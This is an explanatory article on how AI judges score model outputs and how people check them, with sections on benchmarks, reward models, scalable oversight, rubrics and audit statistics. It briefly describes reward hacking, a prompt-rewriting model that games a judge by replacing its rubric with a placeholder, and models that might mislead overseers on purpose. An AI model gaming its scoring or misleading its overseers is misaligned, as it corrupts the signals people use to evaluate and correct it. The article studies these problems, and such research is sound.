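# Human oversight of AI judges and graders

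## What an AI judge does and where people check it

An AI judge is an AI model that scores, labels or ranks outputs, usually those of another model. Researchers also call it a "grader", "evaluator" or "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People use AI judges mainly because one test of a model can yield thousands of answers, which take a person a long time to read. An AI judge grades them faster and more cheaply. It also takes its criteria in ordinary language, so the same model can grade a legal memo or a computer program once someone changes its instructions.

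The practice began as a way to test models and has since spread to other uses. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) lists proposals to use judge models to review scientific papers, mark student work, moderate hate speech and assess job applications. It also describes a problem these uses share. Words like "novel", "harmful" or "strong" have several legitimate readings, and a judge must settle on one to return a score. Human oversight of AI judges means that people decide which reading is right, find out when a judge has applied a different one, and can then change the result.

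### One answer, from task to score

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranks AI models with an index that combines nine evaluations. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AI judges do some or all of the marking in evaluations that make up at least 45 per cent of the index's weight. Ordinary software marks most of the rest, for example by running tests on code. AA-Briefcase, one of the evaluations that use AI judges, shows the whole process.

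Industry experts built a set of business projects, each spanning several simulated weeks, with source files such as Slack exports, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and board papers. Each task has a rubric, a written list of yes-or-no criteria. The model under test works alone in an isolated computing environment without internet access, for up to 500 steps, and submits finished files. An AI judge then receives the task instructions, one criterion and the files. Its own instructions are to pass the criterion only if the files satisfy it, give no partial credit, and write a short reason that cites the files.

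Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three judges from three developers (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) to reduce bias towards work from a judge's own model family. The same judge from the panel decides a given check for every model under test, which keeps the models comparable. But if that judge misreads a criterion, the error can affect every model, and testing more models will not average it out.

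Artificial Analysis then uses the verdicts to calculate part of the index, so someone who reads only the index sees none of them. It first converts pass rates into Elo ratings, a scale from chess in which a rating reflects wins and losses against other players. It merges these with ratings from two side-by-side comparisons, in which judges prefer the submission with the deeper analysis or the more professional presentation. The combined rating *E* enters the index as (*E* − 500)/2000, limited to between 0 and 1, with a weight of 15 per cent. A model rated 1000 therefore gets 0.25, or 3.75 of the 15 available points.

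The judge in this set-up never receives the source files behind the work. Its instructions tell it not to fail a criterion just because it cannot open a source, and to assess citations on whether they are present, specific and well formed. An invented figure with a tidy citation can therefore pass, unless the criterion itself states the right figure. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives some idea of how much this could matter. It compared "blind" judges, which see only the output, with "informed" judges, which also see the source material, and found that a better model did not make up for the missing source. On RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people had marked the defective passages, the most capable blind judge had an F1 score of 0.217 and a mid-tier informed judge 0.336. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real defects that a judge finds with the share of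 its reported defects that are real. On another collection, LLM-AggreFact, the best blind judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where guessing gives 0.5, and the worst informed judge reached 0.775. Both collections test factual support, where the source largely settles the question, so the gap would probably be smaller for a criterion such as clarity.

### Three uses, and the cost of a wrong verdict in each

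Developers use AI judges to score benchmarks, to supply the reward in training, and to flag behaviour in deployed systems. At least in medicine, most of the research is on evaluation. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 articles: 37 on evaluation, 3 on training, and 9 on judges that gave feedback to AI agents within a larger system.

In a benchmark, a wrong verdict misinforms whoever reads the result. Any one error does little damage, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges in three evaluations in August and updated a fourth evaluation at the same time. Most models' index scores changed by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points. These small changes are fairly reassuring, but at least one of the three evaluations, HLE, only requires the judge to decide whether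 an answer matches a reference answer, which is one of the easiest judging tasks.

Strict scoring rules magnify a judge's errors. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, tests whether models can reason over long professional documents. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for its 100 tasks, about 13 for each, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a headline score that credits a task only if the answer meets every criterion. Suppose that a judge wrongly fails a satisfied criterion one time in a hundred, and that its errors are independent. A flawless answer then survives 13 checks with probability 0.99¹³, or about 0.88. At three errors in a hundred the figure is 0.67. The best model in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 33.2 per cent, and without the judge's error rates nobody can say how much of the shortfall is the model's. (Wrong passes push the other way.)

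In training, a judge's verdicts shape the model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, something scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and pick the better one. No developer can hire enough people to score every answer in a long training run, so developers commonly train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as scores. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an early form of this idea, in which a model learns to predict the reward from a few scored attempts and estimates it for the others. A reward model is an AI judge without a written rubric. Nobody can simply read its standard, because it comes from a large number of human comparisons.

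In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge makes the comparisons too. People still write the judge's instructions, but they no longer supply the individual preferences.

Either method is open to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. Amodei and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it is rewarded for how much bleach it uses, which usually goes with clean floors, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Economists use the term Goodhart's law for this pattern, in which a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

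*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case from practice in which one language model judged computer code on a scale of 1 to 5 and another repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions. Software kept whichever version produced ratings closest to the reference scores. When the rewriting model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, the judge had no criteria to apply and returned prose without ratings, and the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. A flat 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the software kept the placeholder.

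This is one practitioner's field report on small test suites, and the loop changed a prompt, whereas training changes the model itself. The same mechanism should still apply to training, because a search that keeps whatever scores well accumulates the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly passes 2 per cent of the answers in a benchmark does limited harm, but a model trained against that judge can learn to produce mostly answers that it wrongly passes.

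In deployment, an AI judge watches a system at work and flags behaviour that someone should stop or examine. A single wrong verdict can do harm. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement. An agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps with tools such as e-mail or a financial account, may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse, and may repeat it before anyone notices. The judge can fail to flag such an action and let it through, or raise a false alarm that interrupts legitimate work and uses up a reviewer's attention. Syed and colleagues list "approval fatigue" among the typical problems of systems that wait for human approval.

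### Author, auditor, authority

People can enter this process before the verdict, after it, or at the moment when something depends on it.

The people who set the grading standard decide what counts as a good answer. Experts did this when they wrote the criteria for GDP.pdf, and people whose comparisons train a reward model do it less directly. Their choices influence every verdict, but they have to write the standard before seeing the answers and cannot foresee all of them.

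An auditor compares a sample of the judge's verdicts with human labels, which are people's verdicts on the same outputs. Artificial Analysis says it picked its new judge in August 2026 for strong agreement with human judgement in its validation tests. Several statistics measure this agreement, and they can give conflicting results. An audit can lead to a better judge or a corrected score, but it doesn't change the verdicts outside the sample.

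A reviewer has authority over an AI judge if they can set its verdict aside, for example by releasing a payment that a monitor has blocked. Receiving a copy of the alert is not enough. Wahi gives the final decision to fixed mechanical checks rather than to a person, and if one of them rejects a change, an AI judge's approval cannot override it. People also chose those checks, but they did so in advance, so the checks catch only the failures that someone anticipated. Wahi therefore keeps an AI judge as well, because no mechanical rule can detect whether a new instruction generalises or fits only the test cases.

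In a small project, one person may do all this. In a larger one, different organisations often share the work. For example, Surge AI created GDP.pdf and Artificial Analysis runs its own implementation of it, so whoever notices a bad criterion may not be able to change it.

### The regress problem

Auditing an AI judge with another AI model would save human effort, but it creates a regress problem, because something must check the second model, and something else must check that.

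*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) states that any judge must give the same verdict to inputs it cannot tell apart. A judge that cannot distinguish a sound proof from one with a subtle gap will pass both or fail both. The verdict does not reveal this problem, because a pass from a judge too coarse for the task looks the same as a pass from an adequate one. Finding out which inputs a judge confuses requires an evaluator that draws finer distinctions, and that evaluator will also have inputs it cannot tell apart.

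Under the same theory, a second judge helps only if it can tell apart two inputs that no existing judge can. An identical copy of the first judge therefore adds nothing, while a weaker model with different blind spots may help. The theory is idealised, since a real judge often tells two answers apart on some occasions and not on others, but the condition is a useful test for any proposal to add more judges.

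*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that when a language model judges a language model's output, the justification is circular, and that neither a better model nor better calibration can fix this. That seems right for a closed loop of models but too strong for most actual arrangements. A program crashes or runs regardless of a model's verdict on it, and agreement between a judge and human labels is also evidence from outside the loop.

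The usual way to stop the regress is to have people make the final check, though they can be wrong too. Mahran counts human evaluators among those with a limited ability to make distinctions, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) calls it "precarious" to treat human judgement as a gold standard, because long answers are demanding to label and people favour answers that match their own false beliefs. It proposes SAGE, a suite of tests for judges that uses no human labels. Such tests can show that a judge is unstable, but they cannot by themselves show that a stable judge is right. Many criteria also have no standard apart from human judgement. For example, whether a reply is considerate depends on what people would accept as considerate, so a judge that disagrees with them about this is wrong.

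Human labels can also cover only part of the data used to test a judge. In Wahi's code-quality benchmark, senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 code directories. A strong model, tuned until it came within 0.3 points of the engineers on average, labelled the other 39. Testing a judge on this benchmark therefore mostly measures its agreement with another model. Wahi admits that this uses a language model in place of ground truth (the correct verdict, independent of any judge), but says the alternative was to have no benchmark.

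### Two definitions of scalable oversight

Having people make the final check in the chain works if a person can, with enough effort, tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight studies what to do when people can't judge the work often enough, or can't judge it at all. These two cases correspond to two definitions of the term.

Amodei and colleagues describe scalable oversight as the problem of ensuring safe behaviour with limited access to the true objective. The designer knows that objective, or at least has a way of evaluating it, such as asking a person, but evaluating it often is impractical. Their example is a cleaning robot that should aim at how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. Nobody can spend those hours on every training attempt, so training relies on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. One framework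 they propose is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but is judged on all of them. A good solution would learn which quick signals predict the true objective, and under what conditions they stop doing so.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) address the overseer's competence in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They define scalable oversight as the ability to provide reliable supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that remains effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. Giving the overseer a few more hours may not help, because the overseer may lack knowledge that the model has, and the model may be misleading the overseer on purpose.

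How far a human label can be trusted depends on the definition. Under the 2016 definition, careful labels are correct but too few, so fitting an AI judge to a small, careful sample is a sensible remedy. Under the 2022 definition, even a careful label may be wrong, and a judge fitted to it will reproduce the mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* says of such tasks that "human approval does not indicate correctness", and describes two ways forward: train models on easier tasks and rely on the training to carry over, or improve the reward signal on the hard ones, for instance by splitting them into parts that people can check. Later authors mostly follow the 2022 definition. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, describes protocols that let evaluators verify the work of models more capable than themselves. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, in *Human-AI Complementarity*,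 prefer the term "amplified oversight", which Bridgers and colleagues explain as using AI to amplify people's ability to oversee AI.

Bowman and colleagues adopted a design called sandwiching, proposed by Ajeya Cotra, to study this before models outperform every expert. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than a typical person and worse than a specialist. Non-specialists try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and specialists mark the result at the end. A simplified first trial used answer keys instead of specialists. People who questioned an unreliable chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone on two sets of multiple-choice questions, and up to 36 points higher than they had scored unaided.

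When people use a model to help check a judge, the regress returns, because they must also check the helper. Bowman and colleagues describe methods in which people supervise a model with the aid of a critique assistant, another model that raises points relevant to the verdict, and then supervise the critique assistant "by the same means". The hope is that each step is easier than the last, because checking whether a single criticism is fair can take less skill than finding the flaw. In nested scalable oversight, as the research institute IAIFI summarises it, trusted models oversee stronger models that people do not yet trust, and those stronger models become the overseers in the next round. Each round therefore depends on the success of the one before. If each had a 90 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, three in a row would succeed about 73 per cent of the time.

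## Writing the standard that the judge applies

The simplest way to give an AI judge a standard is to write it as free text. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes a typical example, a prompt that instructs the judge to compare two answers on factors such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity. The prompt has no rule for when the more creative answer is less accurate, so the judge itself decides which factor matters more.

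A rubric leaves less to the judge's interpretation. Its author can assign points to each criterion, including negative points for content that an answer should avoid. The author can also supply a reference answer for the judge to compare with the answer it is grading.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, uses much more general instructions. People write a short list of principles, such as that the model should prefer the less harmful of two answers. In the first stage of training, a model criticises its own answers against a principle and rewrites them, and developers train it on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, a form of RLAIF, an AI judge picks whichever of two answers fits a principle better, and developers train a reward model on its choices. A few sentences written by people thus guide a very large number of verdicts. In the original experiments, the principles covered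 harmlessness, and people still made the comparisons for helpfulness.

A specific criterion is easier to apply than a general principle, which the judge has to interpret. But a general principle also covers cases that its author never thought of, which a specific criterion would miss.

### Making a criterion checkable

Even "correct" needs a definition. Suppose that someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it replies "Sydney or Canberra". One reader might give it credit for including the right city, and another might not. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, replaces the single word with conditions that a judge can check:

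- The reply clearly gives the right answer or an unambiguous synonym for it.
- It does not also offer a conflicting answer, so "X or Y" fails unless both are right.
- A refusal to answer gets its own label and does not count as a wrong answer.

Under these rules, "Sydney or Canberra" is incorrect. A human annotator following the same guidelines agreed with the judge on 98 to 100 per cent of sampled answers, depending on the question type. Because there was only one annotator, this mainly shows that the definitions are easy to follow. Whether a hedged answer should fail is a separate question, which the researchers decided when they wrote the definitions.

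Some longer tasks also break down into items of this kind. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) tests AI agents on healthcare administration and divides the work into subtasks that an agent either completes or doesn't. Human reviewers assessed each of 60 subtasks twice without seeing the judge's verdicts. The verdicts of the judge, GPT-5.4, matched 112 of the 120 reviews (93.3 per cent), and the reviewers agreed with one another at the same rate.

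### Criteria drift

These examples assume that whoever writes the standard already knows what to ask for. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people often don't know this until they have started grading.

EvalGen is a tool for developers who have written a prompt and want automatic checks on the outputs a model produces from it. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either short programs or instructions for an AI judge. While these run, the developer marks some of the outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the candidate for each criterion that best matches those marks. A report card shows the checks' coverage, which is the share of bad outputs they reject, and their false failure rate, which is the share of good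 outputs they reject.

Shankar and colleagues first compared EvalGen, which gives people a say over the criteria, with SPADE, an automated system that doesn't. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73 per cent of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine checks caught 49 per cent. Both had a false failure rate of 39 per cent. On 84 transcripts of medical calls, both caught only a third of the bad outputs, though EvalGen again used fewer checks.

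The researchers then watched nine practitioners use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. All had experience building products with language models. The standard task was to check whether GPT-3.5-Turbo had correctly extracted up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by the suggested criteria, a reaction that may also make people approve criteria too easily. But as they graded, five wanted to add criteria for kinds of bad output they hadn't expected and also reinterpreted existing criteria.

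Hashtags are a good example. The extraction prompt told the model not to extract hashtags as entities, and every participant had a criterion for this. It turned out to have two meanings:

- The output must not contain the "#" character. "#Nike" fails and "Nike" passes.
- The output must not list anything that the tweet mentions as a hashtag. "#Nike" and "Nike" both fail.

One participant wanted the first rule and another wanted the second, but EvalGen gave both a program that checked for the "#" character. The participant who wanted the stricter rule could state it only after grading several outputs. Grading more outputs would not have helped, because every candidate program was based on the same misreading.

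Shankar and colleagues call this change of standard during grading "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover their criteria partly by grading. If that is right, nobody can complete a standard before seeing outputs. Any wording leaves some cases undecided, and the outputs determine which of them come up. A new model or a changed prompt produces different outputs, so even a standard that worked well last month may be no help with this month's failures.

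The study had only nine people working on a short task, so it can't show that criteria never settle, and theirs might have settled after another hour. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, and compare the process to the way courts keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive. The point about new models holds either way, because a person who has reviewed one model's mistakes has not yet seen the next model's.

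Drift isn't always an improvement. Two participants began by failing any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how the model behaved, they wanted to require only that *most* of the entities be proper nouns. They may have realised that the original rule was too strict, or they may have lowered the bar to suit the model. Changing the criteria in a benchmark also means that scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable. A sensible compromise is to grade a pilot batch by hand, revise the criteria, regrade the batch, and then freeze that version for a round of testing. One participant thought that EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

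### HealthBench and its successors

For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations about health, and GPT-4.1 decides whether a model's response meets each criterion. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria are used in many.

OpenAI used the consensus criteria to check the grader. Physicians assessed 29,511 responses against these criteria, producing 60,896 grades. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) cites a reported macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 against these grades, and obtained 0.707 when it repeated the comparison on a sample. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader gains little by always choosing the more common verdict.

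That number is hard to interpret on its own, because physicians also disagree with one another. The check also omits the criteria written for single conversations, which made up 85 per cent of the criteria in the part of HealthBench that *Does the Citation Matter?* used. Those criteria may well be easier to grade, since many name a concrete fact, but the check didn't test this.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares its grader with physicians. Three physicians who had not helped to write the rubrics made 1,296 criterion-level judgements on one model's responses. The automated grader had a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.861 against their majority vote. The physicians averaged 0.810 when the researchers compared each with the other two and had a fourth settle disagreements. The paper warns against reading the grader's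 lead on the evidence criteria as a sign that it is better than a doctor, because the physicians themselves were unsure how to judge those criteria. Individual physicians' kappa was between 0.48 and 0.69 on whether a response had applied evidence properly.

Researchers can test other judges on GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection that *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) assembled from seven earlier studies. It contains 9,217 scores that physicians gave, using clinical rubrics, to work by clinicians and by AI models.

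All this measures whether a judge applies the criteria as physicians would, not whether the criteria cover what matters. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested the criteria's coverage by inserting a single medical error into an otherwise unchanged response and grading both versions with the same rubric. They used 13 types of error, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, and wrote them without reference to the criteria. Clinicians reviewed a sample and judged in 80 per cent of their reviews that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

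On all three medical benchmarks that Farrow and colleagues tested, the most common result was a tie between the original response and the faulty version. HealthBench had the highest paired AUROC, at 0.599. Paired AUROC is the share of pairs in which the original scores higher, plus half the share of ties, so guessing gives 0.5. For example, if 60 per cent of pairs tied, the original won 30 per cent and the faulty version won 10 per cent, the result would be 0.6. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with about eleven in HealthBench, was close to chance. Rubrics were especially poor at catching wrong doses and numerical thresholds, which the clinicians agreed were serious errors.

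The reason is much the same as in EvalGen. A physician can foresee that a response might fail to send someone with chest pain to hospital, and can write a criterion for it, but nobody can list every wrong number a model might produce. Farrow and colleagues added criteria for their known error types, and one criterion caught 90.6 per cent of the fabricated evidence. But it also flagged many real studies as fabricated, particularly ones published after the grader's training data ended. The inserted errors may differ from the ones models make naturally, so these figures don't give the rate at which HealthBench misses errors in practice. They do show that a high rubric score is weak evidence that a response contains no dangerous mistake.

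### Reference answers

A reference answer supplies facts that the judge may lack. *No Free Labels* compared judges' verdicts with human labels on 1,200 model answers. The questions included finance problems, such as comparing the accounting methods for one company's stake in another. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the research, judges did poorly on questions that they could not answer themselves. When given correct reference answers written by people, the judges agreed much more closely with the human labels and favoured their own answers less. High average agreement can hide this weakness if most of the questions are easy for the judge.

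References also help judges with tasks other than factual questions. In *RAVEL* (2026), a judge comparing two pieces of text agreed with the ratings of 36 annotators with backgrounds in writing 88 to 92 per cent of the time with a reference text and 56 to 72 per cent without one, depending on the task. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that references also raised agreement between 11 open-source judges from 76.6 to 81.4 per cent of comparisons. References edited by people helped the strongest judges too.

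A judge may not follow the reference answer it is given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with ones that conflicted with what the judge had learned in training. Even strong models often failed to grade against the new references, though that was their task. In ordinary use the reference is usually right and the judge may be wrong, so this experiment doesn't directly measure the harm there. It does suggest that a reference works better when the judge doesn't know the answer than when it firmly believes a wrong one.

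### A judge with the official criteria and the answers

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI judge that had very detailed written guidance. Three models took the 2025 qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public procurement. Each wrote a judgment in a set case, and the official examining committee marked it. GPT-4o then marked the same work. Its prompt contained eight criteria from the committee's documents, the maximum points for each, and a twelve-item analysis of how to decide the case.

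| Model that wrote the judgment | Total, committee (of 100) | Total, GPT-4o (of 100) | Legal provisions, committee (of 30) | Legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

A candidate needs 50 points to pass, so the committee failed all three models, but the judge would have passed them. The judge's marks also differed little between the best and worst work. The two sets of marks were much closer on style and language, where the committee gave 7, 7 and 3 out of 10 and the judge gave all three models 8.

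The judge's comments help to explain the gap. Bielik, a small Polish model, relied on paragraph 3 of Article 107 of the procurement law, whereas the analysis in the prompt relied on paragraph 2. The judge called this a "minor discrepancy" and took off two points, but the committee concluded that Bielik had misidentified the central legal issue. The judge also missed errors in Claude's judgment entirely, describing the provisions as "correctly referenced" when the committee found citations of articles that do not exist.

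Better instructions might have closed some of the gap. The committee rejects any judgment with a cardinal error, however many points it earns, and the rubric in the prompt had no such rule. But adding the rule would require someone to define a cardinal error, and one of the committee's objections, that GPT-4.1 had invented a problem not present in the case, would be hard to foresee.

The study covers only three judgments and one judge model, which newer models have since surpassed. The committee also knew that AI had written the work and may have graded it more harshly as a result. That could explain some low marks, but not the judge's failure to notice articles that don't exist.

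AI judges can also be too strict in law. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared answers to legal questions with official answers and agreed with human raters 88.3 per cent of the time. It wrongly passed 0.9 per cent of all the answers and wrongly failed 10.8 per cent, often rejecting answers that were accurate but not specific enough. Comparing an answer with an official one is a much narrower task than weighing the reasoning of a whole judgment.

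A written standard works best for conveying facts to look for and conditions to check. It is much worse at conveying how serious an error is or how good an answer must be to pass. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) shows the difference within a single rubric. People and GPT-5.4 scored a student-policy chatbot from 0 to 2, and the judge's prompt included three calibration examples. On whether answers stuck to the retrieved policy text, which the judge could read, people averaged 1.63 and the judge 1.67. On correctness, the averages were 1.24 and 1.44, and agreement was low (kappa 0.144). In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical models, GPT-5.1 was too strict rather than too lenient. For every model, it marked fewer criteria as met than a judge that the researchers had aligned with physicians, and some models changed places in the ranking. An audit is needed to find out whether a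 judge will be too strict or too lenient, because the rubric's wording doesn't reveal it.

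## Auditing verdicts against human labels

The arithmetic of an audit is simple, but the result can mislead if the auditor chooses the sample badly or collects the labels carelessly.

### Drawing the sample and collecting the labels

A random sample resembles the full set of outputs, but it may contain very few of the cases that matter most. If a judge rejects one output in fifty, a random sample of 200 will include about four rejections, which is too few to estimate how often the rejections are wrong. Auditors therefore often draw a fixed number of cases from each group, such as 100 outputs that the judge passed and 100 that it rejected. This sample no longer resembles the full set, so the auditor has to correct for the difference when calculating the results.

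People should label the outputs without seeing the judge's verdict or its reasons, because either can sway them. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, reports two checks on how an AI agent sorted models' errors into types. Annotators who could not see the agent's label chose the same one in 81.5 per cent of 200 cases. Annotators who saw the label and the evidence for it accepted it in 89 per cent of another 200. This was not a clean experiment, because the cases were different, but the researchers deliberately included borderline cases in the second sample, which should have lowered agreement.

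Ideally, several people label each output, working from the same instructions as the judge. With only one human label, an auditor who finds a disagreement can't tell whether the judge or the person made the mistake. With three, the auditor can use the majority verdict as the reference and measure how often people agree with one another, for comparison with the judge. For example, in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), five experts labeled 135 items for each of three judging tasks. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the expert majority was 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84, all within the range of kappas between pairs of experts.

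### Kappa, sensitivity and specificity

The LongDS-Bench audit is a good example because Xu and colleagues published all the counts. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, decides whether a model's answer to a question about data matches a reference answer. The researchers audited 450 of its verdicts, drawn equally from six subject areas and five models. They describe the sample as 225 passes and 225 rejections, but their results table has 229 and 221. One of three annotators reviewed each case, seeing the question, the reference answer and the model's answer but not the judge's verdict.

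| | Annotator: correct | Annotator: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 207 | 22 | 229 |
| Judge rejected | 9 | 212 | 221 |
| Total | 216 | 234 | 450 |

The judge and the annotators agreed on 207 + 212 = 419 cases, or 93.1 per cent. Two raters who paid no attention to the answers would also agree sometimes. The judge passed 50.9 per cent of the answers and the annotators passed 48.0 per cent. If they had given verdicts at random at those rates, both would have passed 0.509 × 0.480 = 24.4 per cent of the answers and both would have rejected 0.491 × 0.520 = 25.5 per cent. They would therefore have agreed on about 50 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the raters actually covered. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance:

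κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.931 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500) ≈ 0.86

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For graded scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Huang and colleagues used one for a judge that scored formulas on five levels.

Sensitivity and specificity separate wrong passes from wrong rejections, which the agreement rate of 93.1 per cent and the kappa of 0.86 do not. Sensitivity, the share of good answers that the judge passes, was 207/216, or 95.8 per cent. Specificity, the share of bad answers that it rejects, was 212/234, or 90.6 per cent. The judge wrongly passed 22 answers and wrongly rejected 9, so most of its errors were lenient.

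Because each case had only one annotator, some of the 31 disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes. The audit also did not check the reference answers, so it would not have caught errors in them.

### How the mix of verdicts changes the result

The specificity of 91 per cent applies to a sample in which about half the verdicts were passes. In that sample, 9.6 per cent of passes and 4.1 per cent of rejections were wrong. If the judge passed 800 of 1,000 outputs in the full set and the same error rates held, about 77 of the 800 passes and 8 of the 200 rejections would be wrong. The full set would then contain 269 bad outputs (the 77 that the judge passed and the 192 that it rightly rejected), so specificity would be 192/269, or only 71 per cent.

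The judge is no worse in this example. An audit that takes half its cases from the rejections simply contains too many of the bad outputs that the judge caught, because rejections make up only a fifth of the full set. The other statistics change as well:

| Share of outputs that the judge passes | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% (the audit sample) | 95.8% | 90.6% | 93.1% | 0.86 |
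| 41% (roughly the full benchmark) | 93.9% | 93.5% | 93.7% | 0.87 |
| 80% (hypothetical) | 98.9% | 71.4% | 91.5% | 0.76 |

The five models Xu and colleagues tested averaged 41 per cent on LongDS-Bench, with scores ranging from 32 to 48, so the judge's specificity on the full benchmark is probably slightly better than in the audit. The 80 per cent row shows how misleading a balanced sample would be if most answers passed.

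An auditor can avoid this problem by weighting each case by the number of outputs it represents. The same applies to subject areas. Sports supplied 75 of the audited cases in LongDS-Bench, as many as geoscience, although the benchmark has 3 sports tasks and 19 geoscience tasks. Weighting doesn't make the results valid for a future model, however. A better model will give more correct answers, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, so the judge needs a new audit. (Using the error rates to correct a benchmark score is a separate calculation.)

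### Agreement by type of case

An overall kappa can hide a type of case on which the judge does badly. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tests whether AI models refuse to help with research misconduct. It has 270 scenarios, each in five versions: four requests for improper help, ranging from "most overt" to "most covert", and one benign request. GPT-5.5, the main judge, decided whether each response complied or refused. Three people labelled a sample of 1,000 responses, of which 997 were usable.

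GPT-5.5 agreed with the human majority on 90.8 per cent of these responses, with a kappa of 0.857. Kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.852 to 0.894, so the judge seems about as reliable as another annotator. The results for the separate versions are much less even:

| Version of the request | Responses on which all three people agreed | Judge's agreement with the human majority | Judge's kappa |
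|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 79.5% | 87.5% | 0.616 |
| Overt | 92.5% | 93.0% | 0.858 |
| Covert | 77.2% | 77.7% | 0.545 |
| Most covert | 94.0% | 96.5% | 0.910 |
| Benign | 98.0% | 99.0% | 0.870 |

The judge did worst on covert requests and much better on the most covert ones, perhaps because compliance is harder to define for the former. In one scenario, a researcher's final training run has stopped five rounds early. In the covert version, the researcher asks how to write up the result so that the unfinished run doesn't weaken the paper's story. A model might reply with a mixture of honest and dubious advice, and it is hard to say whether that counts as compliance. In the most covert version, the researcher asks for the final row of the results table, including figures for the rounds that never ran, so the judge only has to check whether the model invented those figures. People also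 disagreed most often about the covert version, so the criterion is probably part of the problem.

The overall kappa of 0.857 also makes the judge look better than it is. The five separate kappas average only 0.76. Together with the 90.8 per cent agreement, the overall kappa implies a chance agreement of about 36 per cent, which is too low for two raters who choose between two labels at similar rates. The calculation therefore seems to have treated the labels for benign requests ("helpful compliance" and "false refusal") as separate from the labels for the other requests. Combining the two sets raises kappa by giving raters credit for not confusing them, which they could not do because the type of request determines which set applies.

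Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Meguimtsop and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge the responses as well. The two AI judges agreed on 99.0 per cent of responses to benign requests, with a kappa of 0.820, and on only 92.4 per cent of responses to covert requests, but with a higher kappa of 0.846. The implied chance agreement is about 94 per cent for the benign requests, where one label is far more common, and about 51 per cent for the covert requests. Comparing kappas from two audits therefore makes little sense unless the labels are similarly common in both.

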